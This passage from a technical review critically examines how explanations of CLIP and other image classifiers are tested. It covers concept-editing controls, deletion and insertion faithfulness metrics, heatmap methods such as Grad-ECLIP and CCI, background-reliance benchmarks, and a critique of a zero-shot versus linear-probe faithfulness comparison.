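All of these studies show some effect on the target, although it is small for the strict autoencoder edits. Gandelsman and colleagues show side effects on Waterbirds most clearly because they report results for every group. The typographic defence is also tested well for side effects, since ImageNet covers 1,000 classes unrelated to the attack. SpLiCE's glasses test checks only gender, and checking more attributes, such as hats, beards and age, would be more informative.

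The controls are the weakest part of these experiments. SpLiCE's tests have none. Gandelsman and colleagues ablated 10 random heads in ViT-L/14 and took the best of five attempts, which raised worst-group accuracy from 47.7% to 57.7%. A random edit can therefore produce a 10-point gain, compared with 25 points from ablating the chosen heads. Taking the best attempt makes the control harder to beat, but they don't say whether they also chose 10 heads, or whether ablating those heads changed the embeddings by a similar amount.

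When Joseph and colleagues turned off random units, in most cases neither overall nor worst-group accuracy changed. This is weak support for the chosen units, because turning off an inactive unit changes nothing, and with 500 of 49,152 units active at a patch, a random unit has only about a 1% chance of being active there. The random terms that Ozdemir and colleagues removed from EZPC's scores were a similarly weak control. A fair control would remove unrelated active units until the embedding had moved as far as it did in the real edit. None of these studies reports such a control.

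Even with imperfect controls, a successful edit is stronger evidence than a label that merely looks plausible, because the edit tests a prediction that could fail. Gandelsman and colleagues chose their heads from the text descriptions alone. If those descriptions had been wrong, there would have been little reason to expect classification to improve for both water birds on land and land birds on water. The result supports the claim that the heads carry information about places and that CLIP's labels depend on it, but it doesn't show that the heads respond only to places.

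How researchers choose the parts to edit also affects what a successful edit shows. Joseph and colleagues picked their units by comparing labelled images, so the improvement on CelebA is evidence that those units respond to blond hair or something correlated with it, but not that any names CLIP's text encoder might give them are accurate. Testing the names would require choosing the units closest to the word "blond", without looking at labelled images, and then turning them off.

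## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured?

Tests of heatmaps usually change the picture, whereas editing a concept changes something inside the model. If hiding the regions that the heatmap ranks highest barely changes the model's score, those regions weren't necessary for that score.

Such a test checks whether an explanation shows what the model used, not whether the model used the right thing. Suppose CLIP recognises a water ouzel, a songbird that lives along streams, by the water around it. A faithful heatmap then highlights the water. A heatmap that outlined the bird would look better, but it would be wrong about the model and hide its shortcut.

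Deletion and insertion tests measure faithfulness. Pointing and mask-overlap tests compare the heatmap with the object's position, so they help assess whether the model used the right part of the image. A pointing test checks whether the heatmap's highest point is on the object, as Ozdemir and colleagues did with the indigo bunting. A mask-overlap test compares the highlighted region with an outline of the object, often using intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. Zhao and colleagues report both as tests of localisation, separately from faithfulness.

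We can learn about the model from a localisation test only if the heatmap is faithful. When a heatmap misses the object, the model may have used something else, or the heatmap may be wrong. Prediction trustworthiness, which uses heatmaps to check correct predictions, has the same limitation.

### Deletion and insertion

Suppose a model gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for a complete photograph. We remove the regions in the order of importance that the heatmap claims, and the probability is 0.5 with 25% of the picture removed, 0.2 with 50%, and 0.1 with 75% and 100%. The area under this curve consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of its two ends:

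0.25 × (0.7 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.1) = 0.325

If another heatmap ranked the grass above the dog, the values might be 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, for an area of 0.55. The heatmap with the smaller area counts as more faithful. In an insertion test, which adds the most important regions first, a larger area is better.

Protocols differ between papers. Zhao and colleagues record accuracy over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images instead of one probability. They remove 0.5% of the pixels at a time, stop after 100 steps, when half the picture is left, and average the results. Stopping halfway would change the score in the example from 0.325 to 0.525, so scores from different protocols aren't comparable. The score also depends on where the curve starts, which makes it harder to compare two classifiers.

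A bigger problem is that a photograph with parts missing is unlike any image the model was trained on. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi) replaces the deleted pixels with random noise. If accuracy then falls, the cause may be the loss of pixels the model relied on, or it may be the noise itself. Using blur or a black square instead doesn't entirely avoid this problem.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, by Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, contains a likely example. Grad-CAM had the worst deletion score of 11 methods on CLIP, 0.248. A method that adds up gradients along random directions, included as a lower bound, did better, at 0.106. But on insertion, Grad-CAM was second best with 0.384, and the random method was last with 0.165.

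The coarseness of the maps could explain this. CLIP's ViT-B/32 model cuts the picture into 49 patches. Removing the top 5% of pixels in a coarse map erases two or three patches and leaves the others intact, whereas removing the same number of scattered pixels can damage all 49. A low deletion score may therefore reflect only how much damage the order of removal did. Deleting equally coarse or scattered regions at random would give a fairer baseline.

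### How heatmap methods for CLIP work

One approach is to learn which parts of a picture to blur. Fong and Vedaldi introduced it for image classifiers in 2017. If x is the picture, b a blurred copy and s the model's score for a label, the method looks for a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 at each pixel, that minimises

s(m · x + (1 − m) · b) + λ · Σ(1 − m)

The picture stays sharp where m is 1, and the blurred copy replaces it where m is 0. The first term favors a low score and the second penalizes every blurred pixel, so the mask should blur only what matters most. Agarwal and colleagues object that explanations of this kind depend on what replaces the hidden region. The search could also find a blur that lowers the score without removing much evidence.

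Another approach uses the attention weights inside a vision transformer. A large weight on a token doesn't show that the token's information affected the label, so Generic Attention-Model Explainability (GAME), from 2021, multiplies each weight by the gradient of the score with respect to that weight. If the image token's attention weights are 0.6 for the grass and 0.3 for the dog, and the gradients are 0.1 and 0.8, the products are 0.06 and 0.24, so the dog ranks higher. GAME sets negative products to zero, averages over the attention heads and combines the layers. Zhao and colleagues found that GAME's maps for CLIP are often confusing because CLIP's attention is extremely sparse.

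Their own method, Grad-ECLIP (2025), works mainly with the content that attention passes on. In the last layer, each patch i has a value vector vᵢ, and the layer's output o for the image token is a weighted sum of these vectors. The heatmap at patch i is

Hᵢ = max(0, λᵢ · Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c)

where w_c is the gradient of the image-text similarity with respect to coordinate c of o, and λᵢ is a spatial weight. The sum is large if the patch supplies content that would raise the similarity.

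In Grad-ECLIP, Zhao and colleagues set λᵢ to the patch's attention score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, instead of the model's own attention weight. Suppose three patches have attention scores of 8, 5 and 2. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, so a heatmap based on them would show little besides the first patch. Rescaling the scores gives 1, 0.5 and 0. This makes the map easier to read, but the second patch now has half the weight of the first, while in the model it has about a twentieth. This difference from the model's weights has little effect on the tests. With all spatial weights set to 1, the deletion score on ImageNet rises only from 0.246 to 0.254.

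Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), which Agarwal and colleagues proposed later in 2025, hides whole groups of similar patches:

1. Sort the patch embeddings into K clusters with k-means, so that the dog's patches might form one cluster and the grass another. The published examples use K = 7.
2. For each cluster, set the attention to its patches to zero in every layer and head, and compute the image embedding again.
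3. Measure how far the similarity to the text falls. Divide each cluster's drop by the sum of all the drops, and give every patch in the cluster the result.

Suppose the similarity to "dog" is 0.30, and hiding the dog, the grass or the sky separately lowers it to 0.20, 0.26 or 0.29, respectively. The drops are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing each by their sum, 0.15, gives the clusters scores of 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07. Hiding a cluster can also raise the similarity, giving a negative drop. If the sum of the drops is negative, dividing by it reverses the ranking. The published formula doesn't cover this case.

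CCI removes a group of patches from CLIP's attention and leaves the pixels unchanged, so it doesn't have to replace any with noise or blur. Agarwal and colleagues say that this preserves the input distribution. This is true of the image, but CLIP wasn't trained with groups of patches missing from its attention, so the network is still operating outside its training conditions.

### CCI's test results

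Agarwal and colleagues compared CCI with earlier methods on ImageNet and on MSCOCO, where the task was to find the right image for a caption. They applied all the methods to CLIP's ViT-B/16 model. Two of the methods, MaskCLIP and CLIP Surgery, compare patch features with the text.

| Method | ImageNet deletion | ImageNet insertion | MSCOCO deletion | MSCOCO insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 | 0.172 | 0.103 |
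| GAME | 0.336 | 0.361 | 0.171 | 0.154 |
| MaskCLIP | 0.285 | 0.334 | 0.132 | 0.142 |
| CLIP Surgery | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.179 | 0.142 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 | 0.125 | 0.158 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 | 0.065 | 0.181 |

CCI scores best in every column. Its advantage in deletion is large, especially on MSCOCO, where its score is about half Grad-ECLIP's.

Some of this advantage is expected because CCI chooses regions by hiding them and measuring the drop, much as a deletion test does. The test isn't circular, though, because it adds noise to the pixels while CCI blocks attention, so CCI's ranking had to carry over to a different kind of removal. Comparing CCI with other methods that hide regions would show how much the clusters themselves help. Agarwal and colleagues list RISE, which hides random parts of the picture, among their baselines but leave it out of their tables of scores.

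### How often does the background cause a mistake?

The earlier CounterAnimals benchmark splits photographs of animals into an easy and a hard set according to CLIP's accuracy. The lower accuracy on the hard set is supposed to show that CLIP relies on familiar backgrounds. Agarwal and colleagues checked this by making a CCI heatmap for each wrong prediction and comparing it with an automatically generated outline of the object. If the heatmap overlapped more with the background than with the object, they counted the mistake as background-driven.

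CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background accounted for only 6.2% and 7.3% of these mistakes. These background errors affected 2.0% of all easy images and 3.4% of all hard ones, so they explain about a tenth of the gap in accuracy. Confusions between animals that look alike made up 60% of the mistakes across both sets.

Agarwal and colleagues then built their own benchmark, COVAR, to vary one thing at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image-editing model to place each object against 20 different backgrounds. They then made 11 variants of each of the resulting 33,000 pictures by changing its scale or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, shifting or cropping it. Changing only the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 by 24 points on average. The table shows results for five of the 18 models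 they tested.

| Model and training data | Accuracy, new backgrounds | Background's share of mistakes | Accuracy, object also smaller | Background's share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2% | 15.6% | 25.0% | 33.9% |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 47.9% | 14.0% | 22.1% | 38.2% |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7% | 14.2% | 27.2% | 30.5% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8% | 23.6% | 24.2% | 50.7% |
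| ViT-H, DFN-5B (378 pixels) | 65.2% | 15.9% | 39.3% | 30.4% |

For OpenAI's ViT-B/16, background-driven mistakes rise from 7.5% of all images to 25.4% when the object shrinks. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that models rely more on the background when the object is small, which makes sense because a small object provides less evidence. But part of the increase could also come from the measurement. A small object covers few patches, so a coarse heatmap centred on it can still overlap mostly with the background.

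The same concern applies to their finding that models with smaller patches rely less on backgrounds. A ViT-B/32 model has fewer, larger patches than a ViT-B/16, so its heatmaps are coarser and more likely to spill over the edge of the object. They also claim that carefully selected training data such as DataComp reduces reliance on backgrounds, but this doesn't hold for every model. With new backgrounds, the ViT-B/32 trained on DataComp has a higher share of background-driven mistakes than OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

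All these shares depend on CCI's heatmaps. They also cover only wrong predictions, so they miss cases such as a water ouzel that CLIP labels correctly because of the water. The drop in accuracy doesn't depend on the heatmaps, but some of it may come from the editing model altering the objects or leaving visible flaws, rather than from the change of background.

### Eleven methods on three models

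The best way of making heatmaps may also depend on the model. Kowsar and colleagues (2026) tested 11 methods on ResNet-50, on ViT-Base and on the image encoder of CLIP ViT-B/32. They used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten sets of medical images, and kept only correct predictions. Each method received a rank on six measures, which they then averaged:

- Insertion and deletion.
- PIC and AIC, which restore the highest-ranked regions of a blurred picture. PIC records the model's confidence and AIC records whether the label is correct.
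- Infidelity, the error when the heatmap serves to predict how added noise will change the output.
- Sensitivity, how much the heatmap changes when the picture changes slightly.

PIC and AIC measure the model's response to restored regions, which makes them closer to insertion. Kowsar and colleagues count them as tests of localisation, although neither compares the map with the object's position.

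Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the picture, ranked first on ResNet-50, eleventh on ViT-Base and seventh on CLIP. Grad-CAM ranked first on ViT-Base. Occlusion, which slides a blank square over the picture and records the drop in confidence, ranked first on CLIP. Kowsar and colleagues suggest that gradients are less reliable for CLIP because its training matches images with texts instead of separating classes.

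This explanation is plausible for their medical images but not well supported for ordinary photographs, where Occlusion did poorly on CLIP. The average ranks in the detailed ImageNet results are as follows (lower is better):

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-Base | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.83 | 8.67 | 8.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.50 | 3.33 | 3.67 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.50 |
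| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 5.00 | 3.33 | 3.50 |
| IG-IDGI (a less noisy version of Integrated Gradients) | 5.33 | 6.00 | 3.33 |
| Occlusion | 5.33 | 7.17 | 6.83 |

The best method changes with the model, but the exact order is not very reliable. The paper's summary table gives SmoothGrad an average rank of 2.83 for CLIP on ImageNet, and its selection guide recommends SmoothGrad for that case. However, recalculating the rank from the individual scores gives 5.50, well behind IG-IDGI. PIC and AIC also have identical values throughout the ImageNet results, so the average counts one measurement twice.

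Guided Backpropagation has the best average rank on ResNet-50, yet it still outlined the junco after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised the network, so a good average rank evidently doesn't replace the randomisation check. On the two transformers, its scores are almost identical to those of plain gradients, probably because it changes how gradients pass through ReLU units, which these transformers don't use. Its lower rank there is therefore little evidence of the quality of the transformers' gradients.

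Another reason not to apply the ranking directly to zero-shot CLIP is that Kowsar and colleagues discarded the text encoder, so they didn't test explanations of why a picture matches a class sentence.

### Heatmaps for artworks

In *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, Schneider (2026) did keep the text, and tested seven heatmap methods on zero-shot CLIP. The pictures come from two collections in which people had drawn boxes around saints, symbols and other motifs. For each motif, Schneider kept the part of the heatmap above a threshold, drew a box around its largest connected region and compared that box with the one drawn by a person. For each method, Schneider used the threshold that gave the best results.

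| Method | ArtDL, IoU of at least 0.3 | IconArt, IoU of at least 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Surgery | 52.3% | 28.8% |
| LeGrad | 43.8% | 27.2% |
| gScoreCAM | 38.2% | 23.4% |
| ScoreCAM | 35.6% | 24.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 26.8% | 13.9% |

An IoU threshold of 0.3 is lenient, since two equal boxes that share half their area have an IoU of 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, the accuracy of CLIP Surgery fell to 30.2% on ArtDL and 14.8% on IconArt. On IconArt at the 0.3 threshold, CLIP Surgery found 66% of the large motifs but only 9% of those that filled less than 1% of the picture. The comparison with LeGrad is imperfect, because LeGrad ran on a ViT-B/32 and the other methods ran on a ResNet-based CLIP.

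In a survey, 33 participants, most with basic knowledge of art history, marked the regions of seven artworks that they considered relevant to words such as "snake". They then ranked the seven heatmaps by how well each matched their marks. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM did best. The participants agreed closely about the snake in Franz von Stuck's *Adam and Eve* but not about "lustful" in a portrait of a musician. Several also wrongly marked other mourning women in Botticelli's *Lamentation* as the Virgin Mary.

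Both parts of the study measure agreement with people, not faithfulness. CLIP Surgery did best here, but in the ImageNet deletion test above it did worse than MaskCLIP, Grad-ECLIP and CCI. The two tests used different models and images, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a method's success at finding an object isn't enough to establish what CLIP used.

Schneider's discussion of "thief" in Antonello da Messina's *Calvary* has the same problem. The methods highlighted different parts of the two crucified thieves, and two of the methods responded only weakly. Schneider infers that CLIP hasn't learned "thief" as a concept that carries over to such scenes. That may well be right, but the heatmaps could also disagree because some of them are unfaithful. Covering the thieves and measuring how much the similarity CLIP assigns to the image and the word changes would help to decide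 between these explanations.

### Choosing words by their influence

Explanations in words also need to be tested for faithfulness. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) studies image classifiers such as ResNet-50, which have no text encoder. An earlier method, Text-To-Concept, learns a linear map h from the classifier's features z to CLIP's image embeddings, then chooses the phrases with the highest cosine similarity to h(z). For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, its explanation included the seeds on the ground.

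Yamauchi and colleagues argue that matching the overall features to text describes the picture without explaining the decision. The features represent the seeds because the seeds are there, even if they have no effect on the label. Their method, FaithTrace, asks instead how the class score would change if the features moved towards a phrase. For a phrase t and a class c with score g_c, it computes

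u = ∇cos(h(z), t),  influence = ∇g_c(z) · u / ‖u‖

Both gradients are with respect to z. The vector u is the direction in which the features become more similar to the phrase, and the influence is the slope (directional derivative) of the class score in that direction.

Suppose the features are two numbers, one for seeds and one for orange feathers, and h leaves them unchanged. The picture's features are (0.8, 0.6), "birdseed" is (1, 0) and "orange plumage" is (0, 1). The class score is 0.1 times the first number plus 0.9 times the second.

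| Phrase | Cosine with the picture | Direction u / ‖u‖ | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "birdseed" | 0.8 | (0.6, −0.8) | −0.66 |
| "orange plumage" | 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.8) | +0.66 |

Similarity selects "birdseed", while influence selects "orange plumage". For the real photograph, FaithTrace chose "orange mottled plumage".

The example also shows that a concept can have a negative influence even when it counts in favour of the class, so a negative influence is easy to misread. The seeds have a small positive weight of 0.1, but "birdseed" gets −0.66 because turning towards it means turning away from the feathers. This may be why phrases picked at random from the candidates had a negative influence in 85.5% of cases on ResNet-50, although language models had written them to suit the prediction.

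In the main tests, Yamauchi and colleagues compared the phrases that each method ranked first. On ResNet-50, FaithTrace's phrases had an average influence of 0.060, against 0.014 for Text-To-Concept and 0.031 for TEXTER, an earlier method from the same group. But FaithTrace selects the candidate with the highest influence, so it was bound to score highest on this measure. A second test moves the features by larger steps and records the model's confidence. It is somewhat more independent, but it uses the same directions and would share any error in them.

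FaithTrace is probably right that similarity alone doesn't explain a decision, but influence alone doesn't either. Influence measures whether more of a concept would raise the score, and that can be true of concepts that aren't in the picture. Of the 130 candidate phrases for each prediction, 100 come from a language model that saw only the class name. One phrase for the bee eater was "distinctive chirping sound", which no photograph can show. A phrase should therefore have to pass two checks, that the features contain the concept and that the class score depends on it.

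Applying the formula directly to zero-shot CLIP would make this weakness worse. The class score is then the cosine between the image embedding v and the class embedding t_c, and the influence of a description d is close to

t_c · d − (v · d)(v · t_c)

The first term compares two texts and might be about 0.7, the average cosine between concept names in EZPC's vocabulary. The second is the product of two image-text cosines, so it might be 0.25 × 0.28 = 0.07. The ranking would therefore depend almost entirely on how closely each description resembles the class name, whatever the picture shows. Centring the embeddings first, as SpLiCE does, might reduce this problem.

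## Are explanations of zero-shot CLIP more faithful than those of its fine-tuned version?

A deletion test can also compare two classifiers instead of two heatmap methods. *Intriguing Properties of Visual-Language Model Explanations* (Agarwal, 2023) did this for CLIP and concluded that explanations of the zero-shot classifier are more faithful than those of its fine-tuned version. This short workshop paper is by Chirag Agarwal, not the Aishwarya Agarwal who led the work on CCI. Its main result depends on scores that may not be comparable.

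### What the study compared

The photographs came from two collections. StanfordCars has 16,185 pictures of 196 kinds of car, usually distinguished by make, model and year. The occupation collection has 11,000 pictures of people in ten professions, such as chefs, doctors and engineers.

The fine-tuned classifier in this study is a linear probe. Agarwal froze both of CLIP's encoders and trained only a new linear layer, so the classifier differs from zero-shot CLIP only in the weights of its final layer. The study therefore gives no evidence about models whose encoder weights changed during fine-tuning.

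Agarwal made the heatmaps with Fong and Vedaldi's learned blurring masks. The method optimises each mask as a coarse 28 × 28 grid of values, with penalties on the blurred area and on abrupt changes between neighbouring values, then enlarges it to the size of the picture. The deletion test sets the removed pixels to zero. It covers only photographs that both classifiers label correctly, which are at most 59% of the StanfordCars test photographs.

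| Dataset | Accuracy, zero-shot | Accuracy, linear probe | Zero-shot's improvement in deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| StanfordCars | 58.67% | 78.26% | 18.52% |
| Occupations | 92.70% | 95.80% | 5.44% |

The less accurate classifier had the better deletion score on both datasets, which Agarwal describes as a trade-off between accuracy, explainability and fairness. Agarwal shows the deletion scores themselves only in a bar chart and doesn't specify whether the improvements are relative or in percentage points. If the probe scored 0.50 on StanfordCars, a relative improvement of 18.52% would put zero-shot CLIP at 0.41, while an improvement of 18.52 percentage points would put it at 0.31.

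Explanations of the two classifiers could really differ in faithfulness even though the classifiers share an encoder. Hiding a headlight changes the embedding in the same way for both, but the learned weights may be more sensitive to that change than the weights from text. If the probe relied on many small details spread over the car, a coarse mask might describe it badly. But the deletion scores could also differ for reasons unrelated to the heatmaps.

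### A cosine is not a probability

In Agarwal's study, the mask search lowers the probe's softmax probability for the class, which can fall from 0.9 to almost 0. For zero-shot CLIP, it instead lowers the cosine between the image and the class sentence, which might only fall from 0.28 to 0.20.

This affects how much of the picture the search blurs. Suppose blurring the car's badge adds 0.05 to the penalties, and lowers the probe's probability by 0.3 but zero-shot CLIP's cosine by only 0.02. The search would blur the badge for the probe and leave it sharp for zero-shot CLIP. Agarwal followed the published guidelines for the method's settings and doesn't mention adjusting the penalties for the cosine. If the penalties were the same for both classifiers, the zero-shot masks would tend to be smaller whatever CLIP relied on. That could be why the zero-shot heatmaps in the paper look more localised,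 which Agarwal takes as further evidence that they are better.

Unlike the cosine, the probability also depends on the other classes. Wheels probably raise the cosine with every car name, so blurring them lowers the cosine with "Audi" but may leave the probability of "Audi" unchanged. This can matter a lot when classes are similar, as *Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows. For a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM produced nearly the same heatmap for the correct label as for the grandala, another blue bird, because it explained each class's score separately. Explaining the difference between the two scores instead moved the heatmap to the wings, where the species differ. In Agarwal's study, the zero-shot masks explain a single score while the probe's masks explain a comparison between classes, so the heatmaps could differ even if both classifiers used the same evidence.

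It is also unclear which score the zero-shot deletion curve uses. The paper defines the deletion score with the "predicted class probability", but it also calls the cosine the final predicted score for zero-shot CLIP. If the curve uses cosines, the comparison is meaningless, as we can see by putting some invented cosine curves next to the steep probability curve from the earlier deletion example:

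| Share of picture removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, steep fall | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Cosine, slow fall | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Cosine, no fall until the end | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

The nearly flat cosine curve scores better than the steep probability curve because its area is smaller (0.24 against 0.325). The heatmap in the last row also scores better, although removing the three quarters of the picture that it ranks highest has no effect. A curve that starts at 0.28 and never rises can't have an area above 0.28, however bad the heatmap is. If we divide each area by the curve's starting value, the probability curve is clearly the best at 0.36, compared with 0.86 for the cosine curve and 0.96 for the last row.

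We can't tell from the size of the reported improvement which score the study used. A zero-shot area of 0.24 would be 18.52% below a probe's area of 0.29, or 18.52 percentage points below 0.43. Either score would be plausible for the probe.

### What if both curves used probabilities?

The result would then mean more, because the zero-shot masks would have done better on a score that the search hadn't optimised them for. But the area still depends on where the curve starts.

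Zero-shot CLIP is much less accurate than the probe on StanfordCars, so it is probably less confident too, even when it is right. Suppose the probe's probability starts at 0.90 and zero-shot CLIP's at 0.73, and both fall by the same proportion at every step. The areas are then 0.325 and 0.26, a relative improvement of about 18.5%, even though the heatmaps rank the regions equally well. For the occupations, a starting probability of 0.85 instead of 0.90 would produce the reported 5.44%. This explanation fits the results, since the deletion gap is larger on the dataset with the larger accuracy gap. However, two datasets are too few to establish it, and the paper doesn't report the starting probabilities.

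Confidence also depends on the factor of 100 by which CLIP multiplies its similarity scores before the softmax, and the paper doesn't specify whether the study applied it. Without it, each of the 196 car labels would get a probability of about 0.005 whatever the picture showed, so zero-shot CLIP would have an almost perfect deletion score.

Zhang and colleagues also used StanfordCars to train a linear layer on a frozen CLIP encoder. Their six heatmap methods had deletion scores between 0.023 and 0.027, so close that they consider the whole deletion curve meaningless when classes differ only in small details. They prefer to remove the top 5% or 10% of pixels and measure how much more the target class's probability drops than that of the most similar class. This measure separates their methods better, but it too depends on the classifier's initial confidence.

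Even two classifiers with the same starting score may not be comparable. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give an example with two linear models, each with four inputs and an output of 1.0. They measure the average drop in the output as the inputs are removed in order of importance, so a larger drop is better.

| Contributions of the four inputs | Output after each removal | Average drop |
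|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, because in a linear model the contributions are known exactly. The second gets a better score only because its model relies mostly on one input. Similarly, even if both heatmaps were perfect, a zero-shot classifier that depended mainly on a car's badge would have a better deletion score than a probe that used the badge, grille and headlights.

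Edin and colleagues found this problem in real text classifiers. The best possible score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data. They recommend rescaling each score to the range between the worst and best scores possible under any removal order for that model and input. This rescaling often changed which model appeared more faithful, but rarely changed how explanation methods ranked within a model. The arithmetic of the linear example also applies to images, but these limits don't carry over because the study tested only text.

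### Does zero-shot CLIP read more text?

Some photographs in StanfordCars show the name of the manufacturer or model. Agarwal expected zero-shot heatmaps to highlight this text more than the probe's do, because only the zero-shot classifier uses CLIP's text encoder. The paper includes several examples of this but doesn't report how often it happens.

The proposed reason can't be right as it stands, because the text encoder receives only the class sentence, not the photograph. Any reading of a badge happens in the image encoder, which both classifiers share. Radford and colleagues had created a dataset of sentences printed in black on a white background to test this ability with linear probes.

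Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, tested the image encoder without the text encoder. They replaced each class sentence with a picture of the class name and matched photographs to these pictures, so a photograph of a playground had to match a picture of the word "playground". Accuracy was 15.6% on the scenes of Places365 and 10.6% on ImageNet, compared with about 0.3% and 0.1% for guessing. The image encoder therefore recognises written words and partly connects them with the things they name.

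A linear probe can use this information too. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) wrote a wrong class name on each photograph from a 100-class subset of ImageNet and trained probes to predict the written name. Probes on the final layer were more than 99% accurate for every CLIP model tested. Probes on earlier layers did poorly, with accuracy rising sharply in the second half of the network. Hufe and colleagues traced the reading to at most about 10% of the attention heads. Zeroing these heads' contributions to the image token made the models much better at ignoring the misleading names and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by less than 1%. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) also finds that reading text and recognising objects depend largely on different heads.

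Zero-shot CLIP could still rely more on text in car photographs because of its weights. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, so the embedding of "Audi" may match the written name as well as the shape of the car. A probe learns from photographs of cars, and if the name is unreadable in most of them, the probe is less likely to learn to use it. Agarwal's observation may therefore be correct even though the explanation isn't.

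A direct test would be to cover the manufacturer's name on the car and compare how often each classifier changes its label. Another would be to write the wrong name on it. If zero-shot CLIP changed its answer more often, that would mean it relies more on text, which would also make it easier to fool.

### Faces under black patches

To test for gender bias, Agarwal collected another 200 photographs of people at work, found the faces with a face-detection network and covered them with black patches. A good classifier should recognise a chef by the apron or a doctor by the stethoscope. Agarwal counted how often the heatmap was highest on the covered face.

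| | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 12.50% | 20.45% |
| Men | 21.17% | 29.41% |

The paper calls this share "fairness accuracy", a name that comes from adapting the pointing test. Lower is better, because a hit here means that the heatmap peaks on a face with no visible features, which shouldn't help to identify an occupation. Agarwal therefore interprets the lower values for zero-shot CLIP as less bias.

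Each difference is probably only seven photographs, since the percentages fit 11 and 18 of 88 women, and 18 and 25 of 85 men. How easily chance could produce such a difference depends on how many photographs changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. Among the women, if only seven photographs changed, all in the same direction, a result this one-sided would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. If the 11 and the 18 had no photographs in common, a difference of seven or more would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

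The gap between men and women is also no smaller for the zero-shot classifier than for the probe. Both have heatmaps that peak on men's faces about 9 points more often than on women's.

Agarwal suggests that the probe has learned to use the face's location as a proxy for gender. But the location of a black patch gives little information about gender, and there are simpler explanations for a peak there. Blurring the patch softens its edges and can mix it with a nearby hat or collar, and each value in the coarse mask covers 8 × 8 pixels. A more direct test would check whether the classifiers confuse the occupations of men and women differently. The masked-face test measures possible bias, not faithfulness.

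The paper also reports that deletion scores were 6.16% lower for the photographs with covered faces than for the originals, and describes the explanations for the covered photographs as more faithful. The difference could again come from the starting point, since covering a face may lower the classifier's confidence before the deletion test begins.

### What a fair comparison would need

No replication of the study appears to have been published between 2024 and 2026. The closest later result is in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024), which reports that contrastive fine-tuning on captions made CLIP's explanations locate the named objects much better. This neither confirms nor contradicts Agarwal's finding, because it involves a different kind of fine-tuning and doesn't measure faithfulness. Agarwal's claim still depends on one explanation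 method and one CLIP model of unspecified type, and the results have no error bars.

A better test should put both classifiers on the same scale, for example by recording accuracy instead of a score, as Zhao and colleagues do. If the test uses only photographs that both classifiers label correctly, both curves start at 100%. The masks should also come from the same kind of score, such as the margin between the chosen label and the runner-up. The penalties should be adjusted so that both sets of masks blur equal areas.

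Even when the scales match, a classifier with small margins will lose the right label sooner whichever pixels are removed. Repeating the deletion test with random heatmaps, as smooth as the real ones, would measure this effect. Suppose zero-shot CLIP scores 0.25 with its real heatmaps and 0.35 with random ones, while the probe scores 0.32 and 0.50. Zero-shot CLIP has the lower deletion score, but its heatmaps improve on random ones by 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the probe's. *From What to How* (2025) uses a similar baseline to test CLIP's internal components, comparing each ranking with a random order of the active components.

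The rescaling that Edin and colleagues recommend would take little compute here, because the two classifiers share an encoder. If we divide each photograph into seven regions, as Agarwal and colleagues do in the published examples of CCI, there are only 128 combinations of regions to remove. The encoder would process these 128 versions once, and both classifiers could score the resulting embeddings. We would then know the exact best and worst orders of removal for each classifier.

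The test should also use several explanation methods, because a single method might suit one classifier better than the other. On a single zero-shot CLIP model, Zhao and colleagues measured deletion scores from 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP to 0.408 for Rollout, a method that combines attention weights across layers. Changing the method can therefore lower the score by 40%, about twice the improvement reported for StanfordCars if that improvement is relative. Error bars should show how the results vary between photographs and between probes trained from different random starts. Zhao and colleagues' p-values don't measure this variation, because they compare matching steps on two average curves.

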